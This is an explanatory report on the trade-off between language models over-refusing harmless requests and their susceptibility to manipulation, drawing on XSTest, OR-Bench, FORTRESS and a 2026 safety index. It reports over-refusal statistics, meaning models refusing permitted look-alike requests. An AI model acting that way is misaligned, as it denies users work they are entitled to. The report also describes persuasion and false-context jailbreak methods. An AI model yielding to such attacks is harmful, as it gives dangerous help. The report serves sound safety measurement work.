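# Do language models that refuse fewer harmless requests become easier to manipulate? The measured evidence

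## The two measurements and how they could trade off

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a user's request. The companies that build them train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help poisoning someone. A trained model can still answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic is called a look-alike request. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and researchers measure it as the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses.

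Manipulation means changing how a request is presented so that a model gives harmful help it would otherwise refuse. The user might plead, threaten, or claim to be a doctor. The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of manipulated harmful requests that get harmful help.

Developers want both numbers low, but lowering only one is easy. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* points out that a model that refuses every request would pass any test made up only of harmful ones. Over-refusal, in turn, disappears if the model answers everything. It is harder to determine whether reducing over-refusal also makes a model easier to manipulate.

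### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that look harmful, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others put violence in a harmless setting like a video game, ask what an alarming term means, or ask about a grim historical event. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful questions made by slightly editing the harmless ones, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. These catch models that do well on the harmless questions by answering everything.

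Three authors labelled the answers by hand, and each answer received two labels. The possible labels were full compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, where the model declines and then helps anyway. The results below are from 2023 models and are now dated, but they show what the paired design can reveal. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation.

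| Model | Harmless questions: full + partial refusals | Harmful questions: full + partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

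Tests for over-refusal need to include harmless requests that look harmful, because a model can refuse these while still answering ordinary ones. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against manipulation caused a model to refuse fewer than 1% of everyday science, mathematics and programming tasks on average, but raised its refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer who had checked only the everyday tasks would have concluded that the defences caused almost no unnecessary refusals.

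Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that XSTest has limits. Its questions are short, standalone, and in English. A bad score demonstrates a weakness, but a model that scores well may still fail on other questions. Later test sets such as OR-Bench automatically generate look-alike requests in much larger numbers.

### How researchers measure manipulation

A manipulation test starts with a list of requests that models should refuse. The researchers change how each request is presented, send it to the model, and pass the answer to a judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

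The choice of harmful prompts affects how many attacks a test counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier large comparison of attacks and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. The test counts an answer to such a request as a successful attack, even though the model did nothing wrong by answering. To avoid this problem, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 prompts in six categories of harm that major providers all prohibit. They kept only prompts that models at the time refused when asked plainly, and whose answers a grader could check against known facts.

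Souly and colleagues also changed the scoring. Many earlier studies counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal. Their judge scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is. An evasive or incoherent reply therefore scores about as low as a refusal.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three models. The success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. For one of the three models, they read the 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.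 Persuasion attacks in the same study scored 52.7% with the StrongREJECT instructions and 6.7% with a trained classifier, so a judge that is strict on one type of attack can be lenient on another.

The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. If a single attempt works with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts with no change in the model.

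A judge can make two equally safe systems look different even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of answers from each correctly. If the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on system A, but 90% and 30% on system B, the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Small gaps between models in published tables are therefore somewhat suspect.

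### A threshold model of refusal

Signal detection theory is a simple way to think about both errors at once. In it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) cites a 1966 work as the source of the theory. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the theory to refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

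Suppose a language model gives every request a suspicion score. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for harmful requests follow N(d,1), the same bell curve moved d units to the right. The model refuses any request that scores above t. The number t is the refusal threshold, and d is discrimination, or how well the model tells harmful from harmless requests whatever its threshold. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

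over-refusal = 1 − Φ(t)

harmful compliance = Φ(t − d)

The last column of the table shows what happens when an attacker manages to lower the scores of harmful requests by one unit.

| Discrimination d | Threshold t | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance after a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
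| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With d fixed at 3, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 removes about nine in ten wrong refusals and multiplies harmful compliance by more than four. Every setting with d = 3 lies on a single curve, so changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. A model with d = 4 has a better curve, and at t = 2 it wrongly refuses 2.3% of harmless requests and complies with 2.3% of harmful ones. No threshold achieves both rates when d is 3.

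The frontier is the set of models or settings that no other beats on both over-refusal and attack success. Once a developer reaches it, they can lower one rate only by raising the other, until better training or better information moves the frontier.

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to calculate t and d from a pair of refusal rates. If we count only full refusals in the XSTest results, removing Llama 2's system prompt raised its threshold from about 0.3 to 1.1 and left d close to 3, so the model moved almost entirely along one curve. GPT-4 refused the same share of harmful questions as Llama 2 without its prompt, but less than half as many harmless ones, which gives a d of about 3.5. Mistral's safety prompt changed both quantities, lowering t from 2.4 to 1.3 and raising d from 1.7 to 2.5. These are rough figures. Llama 2 and GPT-4 failed to fully refuse between one and five of the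 200 harmful questions, so a few more or fewer refusals would change d noticeably.

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a much larger test, giving 13 models eight families of system prompt while keeping the users' requests the same. Some prompts stressed refusal, others direct answers or clarifying questions. Discrimination differed greatly between models, but the prompts mostly moved the threshold. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. More explicit instructions also made models more inclined to refuse, while average discrimination hardly changed, from 2.36 with vague instructions to 2.41 with the most explicit ones. The evidence is solid for the ten open-weight models, which faced 850 requests under each prompt, but limited for the three leading commercial models, which faced only 28 to 30. Still, the finding gives a reason to expect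 a trade-off when a developer reduces over-refusal only by rewording instructions.

The model represents manipulation as the shift in the table's last column. At d = 3 and t = 2, a shift of one unit raises harmful compliance from 15.9% to 50%. Loosening the threshold from t = 1.5 to t = 2 reduces over-refusal by 4.4 points with or without the shift, but it raises harmful compliance by 9 points on plain requests and 19 points on manipulated ones. A developer who tests only plain harmful requests will therefore underestimate how much a looser threshold increases compliance with manipulated ones.

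Better discrimination on plain requests does not guarantee safety, because the size of the shift an attack causes is a separate property of the model. If an attack moves scores by two units in a model with d = 4 and t = 2, harmful compliance is again 50%. The single score is also a simplification. *HARC* (2026) reports measurements inside a model indicating that some attacks weaken its internal signal that a request is harmful, while others leave that signal in place and suppress the signal that leads to refusal.

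### Persuasion attacks and false-context attacks

A persuasion attack applies social pressure or argument without adding any relevant fact about the request. A false-context attack adds an invented fact, such as a profession or a permission, that would make the request legitimate if it were true. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the model should help if everything the user said were true. It should not give instructions for a poisoning to someone who is desperate and in a hurry, even if both are true. But if a user asking about lethal doses really is a hospital pharmacist, the model may well owe them an answer.

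Published lists of attacks separate persuasion from false context differently than this report does. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) counts emotional appeals, urgency and coercion as persuasion, along with appeals to authority, whether the authority is real or fabricated. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists strategies that models use to persuade others. Its categories are closer to this report's because it separates false information from threats and group pressure. Published success rates for "persuasion" may therefore include some false context.

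The two attacks call for different remedies. A model can learn to ignore pressure without disadvantaging honest users, because a harmless request stays harmless however rudely or tearfully someone makes it. But if it also ignores the context users give, it will refuse a real pharmacist as well as someone pretending to be one.

Training cannot entirely remove that second difficulty. If an honest user and a liar send exactly the same text and the model sees nothing else, it gives both of them the full answer with the same probability, q. The liar succeeds with probability q and the model refuses the honest user with probability 1 − q, so over-refusal and attack success on such a pair always add up to 100%. In the threshold model, this is the case d = 0, where the two bell curves coincide. The wording of real liars' requests often contains clues to the lie, and a better model can detect more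 of them, but the limit applies wherever the texts match.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says the model usually cannot verify what users claim. It proposes imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the policy for replying that is best for all of them together. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions. By this reasoning, if one sender in 1,000 is malicious, refusing everyone is better only when the harm that person could do is more than 999 times the benefit to each honest sender.

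There are two ways around the limit. One is to give the system evidence from outside the conversation. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) considers dual-use requests, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends, and proposes that users prove their identity or credentials before they receive answers in sensitive categories. If a provider asks for proof only where the model would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The paper does not test the proposal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends vetting users, and adds that providers need to check whether later queries fit the purpose a user stated, since a person with genuine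 credentials can still misuse an answer.

The other way is to write an answer that helps without enabling harm. Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Naming the products to keep apart, and explaining why, helps the majority who ask out of caution and gives a malicious sender very little. Such an answer is neither a refusal nor harmful help, so those two rates no longer have to sum to 100%. Some honest users, however, need the detail it leaves out. Test results also depend on how the judge classifies such answers. Under the XSTest rules, a reply that offers only alternatives and never addresses the question counts as a full refusal.

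### What evidence would show a trade-off

Evidence for a trade-off has to include both measurements on the same models and the same topics. A model can refuse many requests about chemistry but few about fraud, so we would learn little about any common threshold from a look-alike test on one subject and an attack test on the other. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) matches the topics by pairing each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart.

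Even matched tests on many models can hide the trade-off, because models differ in discrimination (d) as well as in threshold (t). Suppose one model has d = 3 and t = 1.5, and another has d = 4 and t = 2.5. Over-refusal is 6.7% in the first and 0.6% in the second, while harmful compliance is 6.7% in both, so the comparison suggests that lower over-refusal involves no trade-off. But if the second model's developer lowered its threshold to 2, the model would comply with only 2.3% of harmful requests and would refuse more harmless ones.

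The most informative comparisons test the same model before and after a single change to its training, system prompt or filter, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts. They should include harmful requests in both plain and manipulated form. If over-refusal falls and the model complies more often with both forms, the developer has probably just moved the threshold. If over-refusal falls and the model complies no more often with either form, it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If over-refusal falls and the model complies more often only with the manipulated form, it has become more responsive to what users tell it, true or false, and a test without manipulated requests would have missed the change.

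## Comparing many models in 2024 and 2026: OR-Bench and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

By 2024, XSTest's hand-written questions had become too easy, with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B answering nearly all of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a large set of automatically generated harmless requests that look harmful. It tested dozens of models on these and on harmful requests, and the models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

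### How Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench

Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, first wrote about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, including violence, privacy, deception and sexual content. The researchers then had the same model rewrite each request into five harmless ones that other models might still refuse. For example, a request for help breaking into a house became a question from someone who had lost their keys. Early rewrites often just set the harmful act in a film or added the word "legal", so the researchers changed the instructions to rule out both.

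Some rewrites were still harmful, so three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) voted on each one. These judges sometimes flagged a harmless prompt because of a single word, such as "illegal" in a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal. The researchers therefore had a lightly restricted model answer the flagged prompts, and kept each prompt whose answer the judges rated safe. This left 80,000 look-alike requests. The researchers also took a separate set of 600 harmful requests, called toxic prompts in the paper, from those that failed this check. They use this set to detect models that answer everything.

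Newer models refused few of the 80,000 prompts, so the researchers also made a hard subset of about 1,000, drawn at random from those that at least three leading models had refused. Refusal rates on this subset are far higher than a user would normally see. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset but 9% of the full set.

On a sample of 100 prompts, the three judges together labeled 93% correctly, compared with 94% for a human expert, but they labeled 16% of the harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate from this that about 1.8% of the final prompts are harmful. The check somewhat favored the judges, because the "correct" label was the majority of five votes and the judges together cast one of them. Harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless are also more likely to be refused, which would concentrate them in the hard subset. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this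 subset may contain toxic or debatable prompts.

OR-Bench also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge and dropped it as too conservative. Opus agreed with Llama 3 70B on 56% of prompts, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with Llama on 82%. If Opus had been one of the three judges, some of the prompts it refused would have counted as harmful and its refusals as correct. A model's over-refusal rate therefore depends partly on which judges decide what is harmless.

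### The correlation between refusing harmful and harmless requests

Cui and colleagues sent the prompts to 32 models from eight families, without a system prompt. They scored the full set by searching the responses for refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 to judge responses to the hard subset and the toxic prompts. They counted indirect refusals as refusals.

OR-Bench ranked the models twice, by how many toxic prompts they refused and by how many hard harmless requests that look toxic they refused, each as a share of the total. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. An earlier calculation with 25 models gave 0.878, the figure that *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* quotes.

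The table lists some of the models. A dash means that the paper gives no result for the full set.

| Model | Over-refusal, full set | Over-refusal, hard subset | Toxic prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 2.4% | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | – | 12.7% | 3.5% |
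| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.2% | 9.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 88.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 9.7% | 27.2% |

The correlation also holds on the full prompt set, where the rank correlation between over-refusal and refusal of toxic prompts is also about 0.88 across the 20 models in the paper's tables. The hard subset alone would be weaker evidence, because several of these models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, helped select its prompts, and a model is bound to do badly on a test made partly from its own refusals.

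Under the threshold model, a correlation this strong suggests that the models of 2023 and 2024 differed more in their thresholds than in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But not every model had to make the same trade-off. GPT-4 Turbo refused the same number of hard look-alike requests as the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but answered less than a tenth as many toxic prompts.

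### Changes between versions of the same model

The three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo are the best-known example of the trade-off in OR-Bench. Between March 2023 and January 2024, over-refusal on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, and the share of toxic prompts answered rose from 5.3% to 37.9%. Cui and colleagues conclude that OpenAI seems to have given up some safety to reduce wrong refusals.

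However, on the full set, nearly all the drop in over-refusal came with the intermediate version, from June 2023, which cut it from 34.7% to 2.4% while answering only 2.6 percentage points more of the toxic prompts. The January 2024 version cut over-refusal by another 1.5 points but answered 30 points more of the toxic prompts.

The threshold model gives similar results. On the full set, discrimination (d) rose from about 2.0 to 3.4 with the June version, then fell to 2.7 with the January one. On the hard subset, it rose from 1.4 to 1.7, then fell back to 1.4. The June update therefore looks like a real improvement, and the January update looks like a looser threshold combined with somewhat worse discrimination. OpenAI may have changed many other things between versions, so we cannot tell from these figures whether its efforts to reduce over-refusal caused the rise in harmful compliance.

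Meta's Llama models also became more permissive, in two different steps. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, over-refusal on the hard subset fell by 58 points and compliance with toxic prompts rose by 21. Discrimination (d) barely changed, from about 1.0 to 1.1, so this was almost entirely a change in the refusal threshold. With Llama 3.1 70B, over-refusal fell from 37.7% to 3.0% while compliance with toxic prompts rose by only about 9 points, which raised d to about 2.4. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the two older models were used to help select the hard prompts and Llama 3.1 was not.

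Google's Gemini moved in the opposite direction. Version 1.5 Pro refused 88% of the prompts in the hard subset, up from 9.7% for version 1.0 Pro, and answered almost no toxic prompts.

Cui and colleagues also ran a cleaner test that changed only the system prompt. When they told four models to be both helpful and safe, all four refused more toxic prompts and more of the hard look-alike requests. For the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals rose by about 35 points on the toxic prompts and about 55 points on the look-alikes. By those figures, its discrimination was almost unchanged at about 1.4, so the instruction only moved the threshold. Mistral Large's refusals rose by about 20 points on the toxic prompts and about 10 points on the look-alikes, and its discrimination improved from about 1.9 to 2.3. The GPT-3.5 result matches Gupta and Tanwisuth's later finding about system prompts.

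### Why OR-Bench does not measure manipulation

All of these results concern harmful requests asked plainly, and the toxic set contains no pleading, invented professions or disguised requests. Cui and colleagues describe over-refusal as a matter of everyday use, and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards as a separate, worst-case problem. The 0.89 correlation is therefore evidence of a trade-off between over-refusal and ordinary refusal, but it doesn't show whether models with less over-refusal are easier to manipulate.

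A model that does better than another on plain toxic prompts could still do worse under attack, because the same attack can shift suspicion scores further in one model than in another. GPT-4 Turbo clearly handled plain toxic prompts better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but we would need to test both models under attack to learn whether it would still do better. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that more recent models with strong results on standard safety benchmarks fell below 6% on its worst-case safety measure in adversarial tests.

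OR-Bench tests several defences against manipulation on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, but only to measure their side effects. Most of the defences increased refusals of both toxic and harmless prompts. Showing the model examples of refused requests produced the most refusals of both kinds. SmoothLLM, which varies the wording of a request and combines the model's answers, had only a slight effect on either. The tests again used plain toxic prompts, so they measure how the defences affect honest users but not how well they protect against an actual attack.

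The toxic prompts in OR-Bench also vary a lot in seriousness, and one asks for discreet ways to have sex in public. GPT-4o answered 15.1% of the toxic prompts overall, but 46.8% of the sexual ones and none of those about self-harm. On AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 12.7%, about a third of its rate on OR-Bench. The two tests rank seven models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991, so the ranking is fairly robust. But a developer that permitted more sexual content would look less safe on OR-Bench even if its model gave no more help with violence or weapons.

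### The Safety Index of December 2026

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index that compares 56 models and also covers manipulation. The index combines five evaluations. Four come from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. FORTRESS is Knight and colleagues' set of paired adversarial and harmless prompts. The fifth evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether a model keeps refusing when someone applies common adversarial techniques. The company plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

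The index matches its harmful and harmless requests by type of harm, and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis chose these harms with industry partners, as part of a wider list of risks that it developed with Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The current categories include child safety, self-harm, offensive cyber operations, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because the right answer depends heavily on context.

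This choice makes the labels more reliable than OR-Bench's. Few people would dispute that a model should refuse to help build a chemical weapon, but reasonable people disagree about whether it should answer a question on morally ambiguous ways to make money. However, the choice also excludes many of the cases where we would expect the trade-off to be worst. If a request has no legitimate use, a model can ignore whatever the user claims about their job and still turn away hardly any honest professionals. Offensive cyber operations are a partial exception, since security staff attack their own systems to find flaws. A model could therefore do well on the index and still handle the trade-off badly on medical or legal questions, where a true claim about the user's role should change the answer.

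### How a weighted score can favour over-refusal

Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones in a single score. It uses what it calls a refusal-weighted mean, which counts refusing harmful requests more heavily because the harms are so serious. If R is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, C is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers, and w is the weight on refusals, a simple version of such a score is

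score = wR + (1 − w)C

Take two invented models and, purely for illustration, a weight of three quarters on refusals.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with equal weights | Score with w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 72% | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| B | 91% | 90% | 90.5 | 90.8 |

Model A wrongly refuses 28% of harmless requests and Model B only 10%, yet A ranks higher when refusing harmful requests counts for three quarters of the score. A scores 7 points higher than B on harmful requests and 18 points lower on harmless ones, so it ranks higher whenever w, the weight on harmful requests, is above 18/25, or 0.72.

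In the threshold model, both invented models have a discrimination of about 2.6, but A has a lower threshold. A developer could therefore turn B into A by lowering its threshold, which would raise this kind of score without improving the model's judgment. With the same weight, a model that refused everything would score 75, slightly more than one that refused 70% of harmful requests and answered 88% of harmless ones.

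The weighting is still defensible. At w = 0.75, refusing one more point of harmful requests counts as much as answering three more points of harmless ones, and even that may be too little for requests for help with weapons. But the weight reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, and the right value depends on who uses the model and for what, so a hospital and a children's homework service would choose different weights.

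The single score also makes it harder to tell whether models that refuse fewer harmless requests are easier to manipulate. A model can improve its score by refusing more direct harmful requests, by resisting more attacks or by answering more harmless requests. To look for a trade-off, we need separate results for each.

### Proprietary services and open-weight models

Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services. It ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. These classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. The company reasons that a motivated attacker could reach each kind of model this way, since someone who downloads a model can leave out the classifier, which a customer of a proprietary service can't do.

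That is a sensible way to compare the risk from attackers, but a poor way to compare how well developers trained their models, because a proprietary result may combine the model's own refusals with blocks by a classifier. Suppose a model alone refuses 80% of manipulated harmful requests, and a classifier catches 90% of the rest. Together they stop 98%. If the model also refuses 5% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 2% of the others, over-refusal rises from 5% to 6.9%. An open-weight model with identical training would score 80% and 5% when tested alone, and 98% and 6.9% with the same classifier.

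How a model is accessed therefore affects both its measured over-refusal and its measured resistance to attack. If proprietary services have somewhat more over-refusal and much better resistance, a table of all 56 models could show a trade-off that comes largely from classifiers. But if the classifiers add almost no wrong refusals, the same table could suggest that some developers had removed the trade-off through training. Artificial Analysis's separate ranking of open-weight models allows a cleaner comparison because all of them ran under the same conditions.

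For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues accessed all 32 models, including the open-weight ones, through public interfaces rather than separating them in this way. A difference between the 2024 and 2026 results for open-weight models could therefore come partly from how the testers ran them.

### Does the 2024 pattern still hold?

The 2026 results from *RefusalBench*, a leaderboard for prompts about biological research, give each model's refusal rates for benign and dangerous prompts separately. Among the nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, refusal of benign prompts ranged from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. No single test, including this one, supplies all the evidence we would want.

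The leaderboard's main measure, Youden's J, is the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. It weights both errors equally, so it penalizes over-refusal much more than the index does. A model that refuses 3% of benign prompts and at least 95% of dangerous ones scores at least 92 out of 100, while one that refuses 91% of benign prompts can score at most 9.

OR-Bench contained a spread just as wide as this one. Of its 32 models, 15 refused at least 95% of toxic prompts, and their over-refusal on the hard subset ranged from 12.7% to 99.8%. The correlation across all 32 models was still 0.89, because nearly all the models that answered many toxic prompts had low over-refusal. A wide spread among models that reliably refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't show that the old trade-off has gone, since it leaves out the models that often answer them. Grok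 4.20's result does show that a 2026 model can refuse nearly all plainly dangerous biology prompts without refusing many benign ones. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was the only model in OR-Bench to come close to that combination.

The most recent figures on manipulation come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company attacks models with single messages and longer conversations and reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. In November 2026 tests, the rate for help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 6.2%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times to get help with chemical weapons would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 69% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

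To tell whether these attack rates reflect a trade-off, we would also need to know how often the same models refuse harmless chemistry and biology questions. GPT-6.2 Astra might be harder to manipulate because it refuses more of everything, because it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because OpenAI screens its requests with a better classifier. *RefusalBench* can't provide those refusal rates because its figures for Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 are for different models and prompts.

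The published figures therefore do not establish whether the 2024 pattern still holds, even for plain requests. The Safety Index could help answer this better because it tests many models both on harmless requests and under attack. Researchers could rank only its open-weight models by over-refusal and by attack success on the same types of harm, then check whether the models that refuse the fewest harmless requests are also the easiest to manipulate.

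## FORTRESS: matched harmful and harmless prompts on 26 models

FORTRESS pairs harmless prompts with attacks that experts wrote to get past a model's safeguards, whereas the correlation in OR-Bench came from plain harmful requests. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, published FORTRESS in June 2025 with results for 26 models. The models that refused fewer harmless prompts generally gave more harmful help in response to the attacks, though a few did fairly well on both measures.

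### How FORTRESS pairs and scores its prompts

Between March 24 and April 18, 2025, Scale AI's red teamers, who attack AI systems to find weaknesses, tried different tactics on leading models. They turned each tactic that worked into a single message, which another expert reviewed. Knight and colleagues collected 1,010 of these adversarial prompts and published 500, keeping the rest private so that the answers could not leak into models' training data. Of the public prompts, 188 concern crime and fraud, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and 132 concern political violence and terrorism. FORTRESS excludes offensive hacking, partly because it is hard to grade automatically.

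The red teamer who wrote each adversarial prompt also wrote its harmless counterpart. In one pair about the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, the harmless prompt asks for an account of the event, and the adversarial prompt asks for a modern version in which the robbers defeat current security systems.

Every adversarial prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes/no questions, such as whether the answer names specific chemicals needed for an explosive. Three judge models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each question, and the majority decides. An answer's risk score is the percentage of questions answered yes, so two out of five gives 40. A model's risk score is the average over all the adversarial prompts. On the public set, Knight and colleagues found that the judges agreed with humans 89% of the time. The researchers had already discarded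 the 60 rubrics with the worst agreement, which probably raised that figure.

A separate model, GPT-4o mini, checks whether each harmless prompt was answered or refused. It was right about 95% of the time in the researchers' own test. It can't often mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal, because it recorded refusals on only 0.49% of the harmless prompts for one model. Otherwise, an error rate of about 5% could be a serious problem, since most models refuse fewer than 6% of these prompts.

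The risk score gives credit for partial help, so it differs from an attack success rate. A score of 40 could mean complete help with 40% of the prompts or partial help with all of them. A detailed answer satisfies more of the rubric than a vague one, so a more capable model may get a higher risk score than a weaker model that refuses just as often. The rubrics also don't measure whether the harmful content is correct. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tested a defence that puts errors into harmful answers instead of removing the answers, and the FORTRESS scores of all six models tested stayed the same.

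### Scores and frontier

The table gives results from Knight and colleagues' FORTRESS leaderboard, which uses both the public and private prompts. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. All of these models are now historical.

| Model | Developer | Risk score | Over-refusal | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 12.96 | 21.07% | Yes |
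| o3 | OpenAI | 16.01 | 7.42% | Yes |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | Anthropic | 18.06 | 5.24% | Yes |
| o1 | OpenAI | 19.38 | 5.05% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 20.61 | 6.03% | |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 21.49 | 5.14% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 24.37 | 5.04% | Yes |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | Anthropic | 24.76 | 1.89% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 27.61 | 2.52% | |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 30.05 | 5.65% | |
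| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 30.41 | 13.16% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 38.01 | 4.45% | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 40.09 | 4.95% | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 44.18 | 1.09% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 44.79 | 2.18% | |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 47.18 | 1.68% | |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 48.07 | 2.27% | |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | 50.61 | 4.45% | |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 53.02 | 2.87% | |
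| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 53.86 | 3.17% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Google | 54.89 | 1.38% | |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | 56.06 | 2.77% | |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 56.43 | 1.19% | |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | 59.19 | 1.38% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | Google | 61.68 | 1.58% | |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 74.39 | 0.49% | Yes |

Across the 26 models, the risk and over-refusal scores have a Spearman correlation of about −0.78. The correlation is negative because the risk score counts harmful help, while OR-Bench's 0.89 came from counting refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Knight and colleagues give no coefficient but also describe the scores as inversely correlated.

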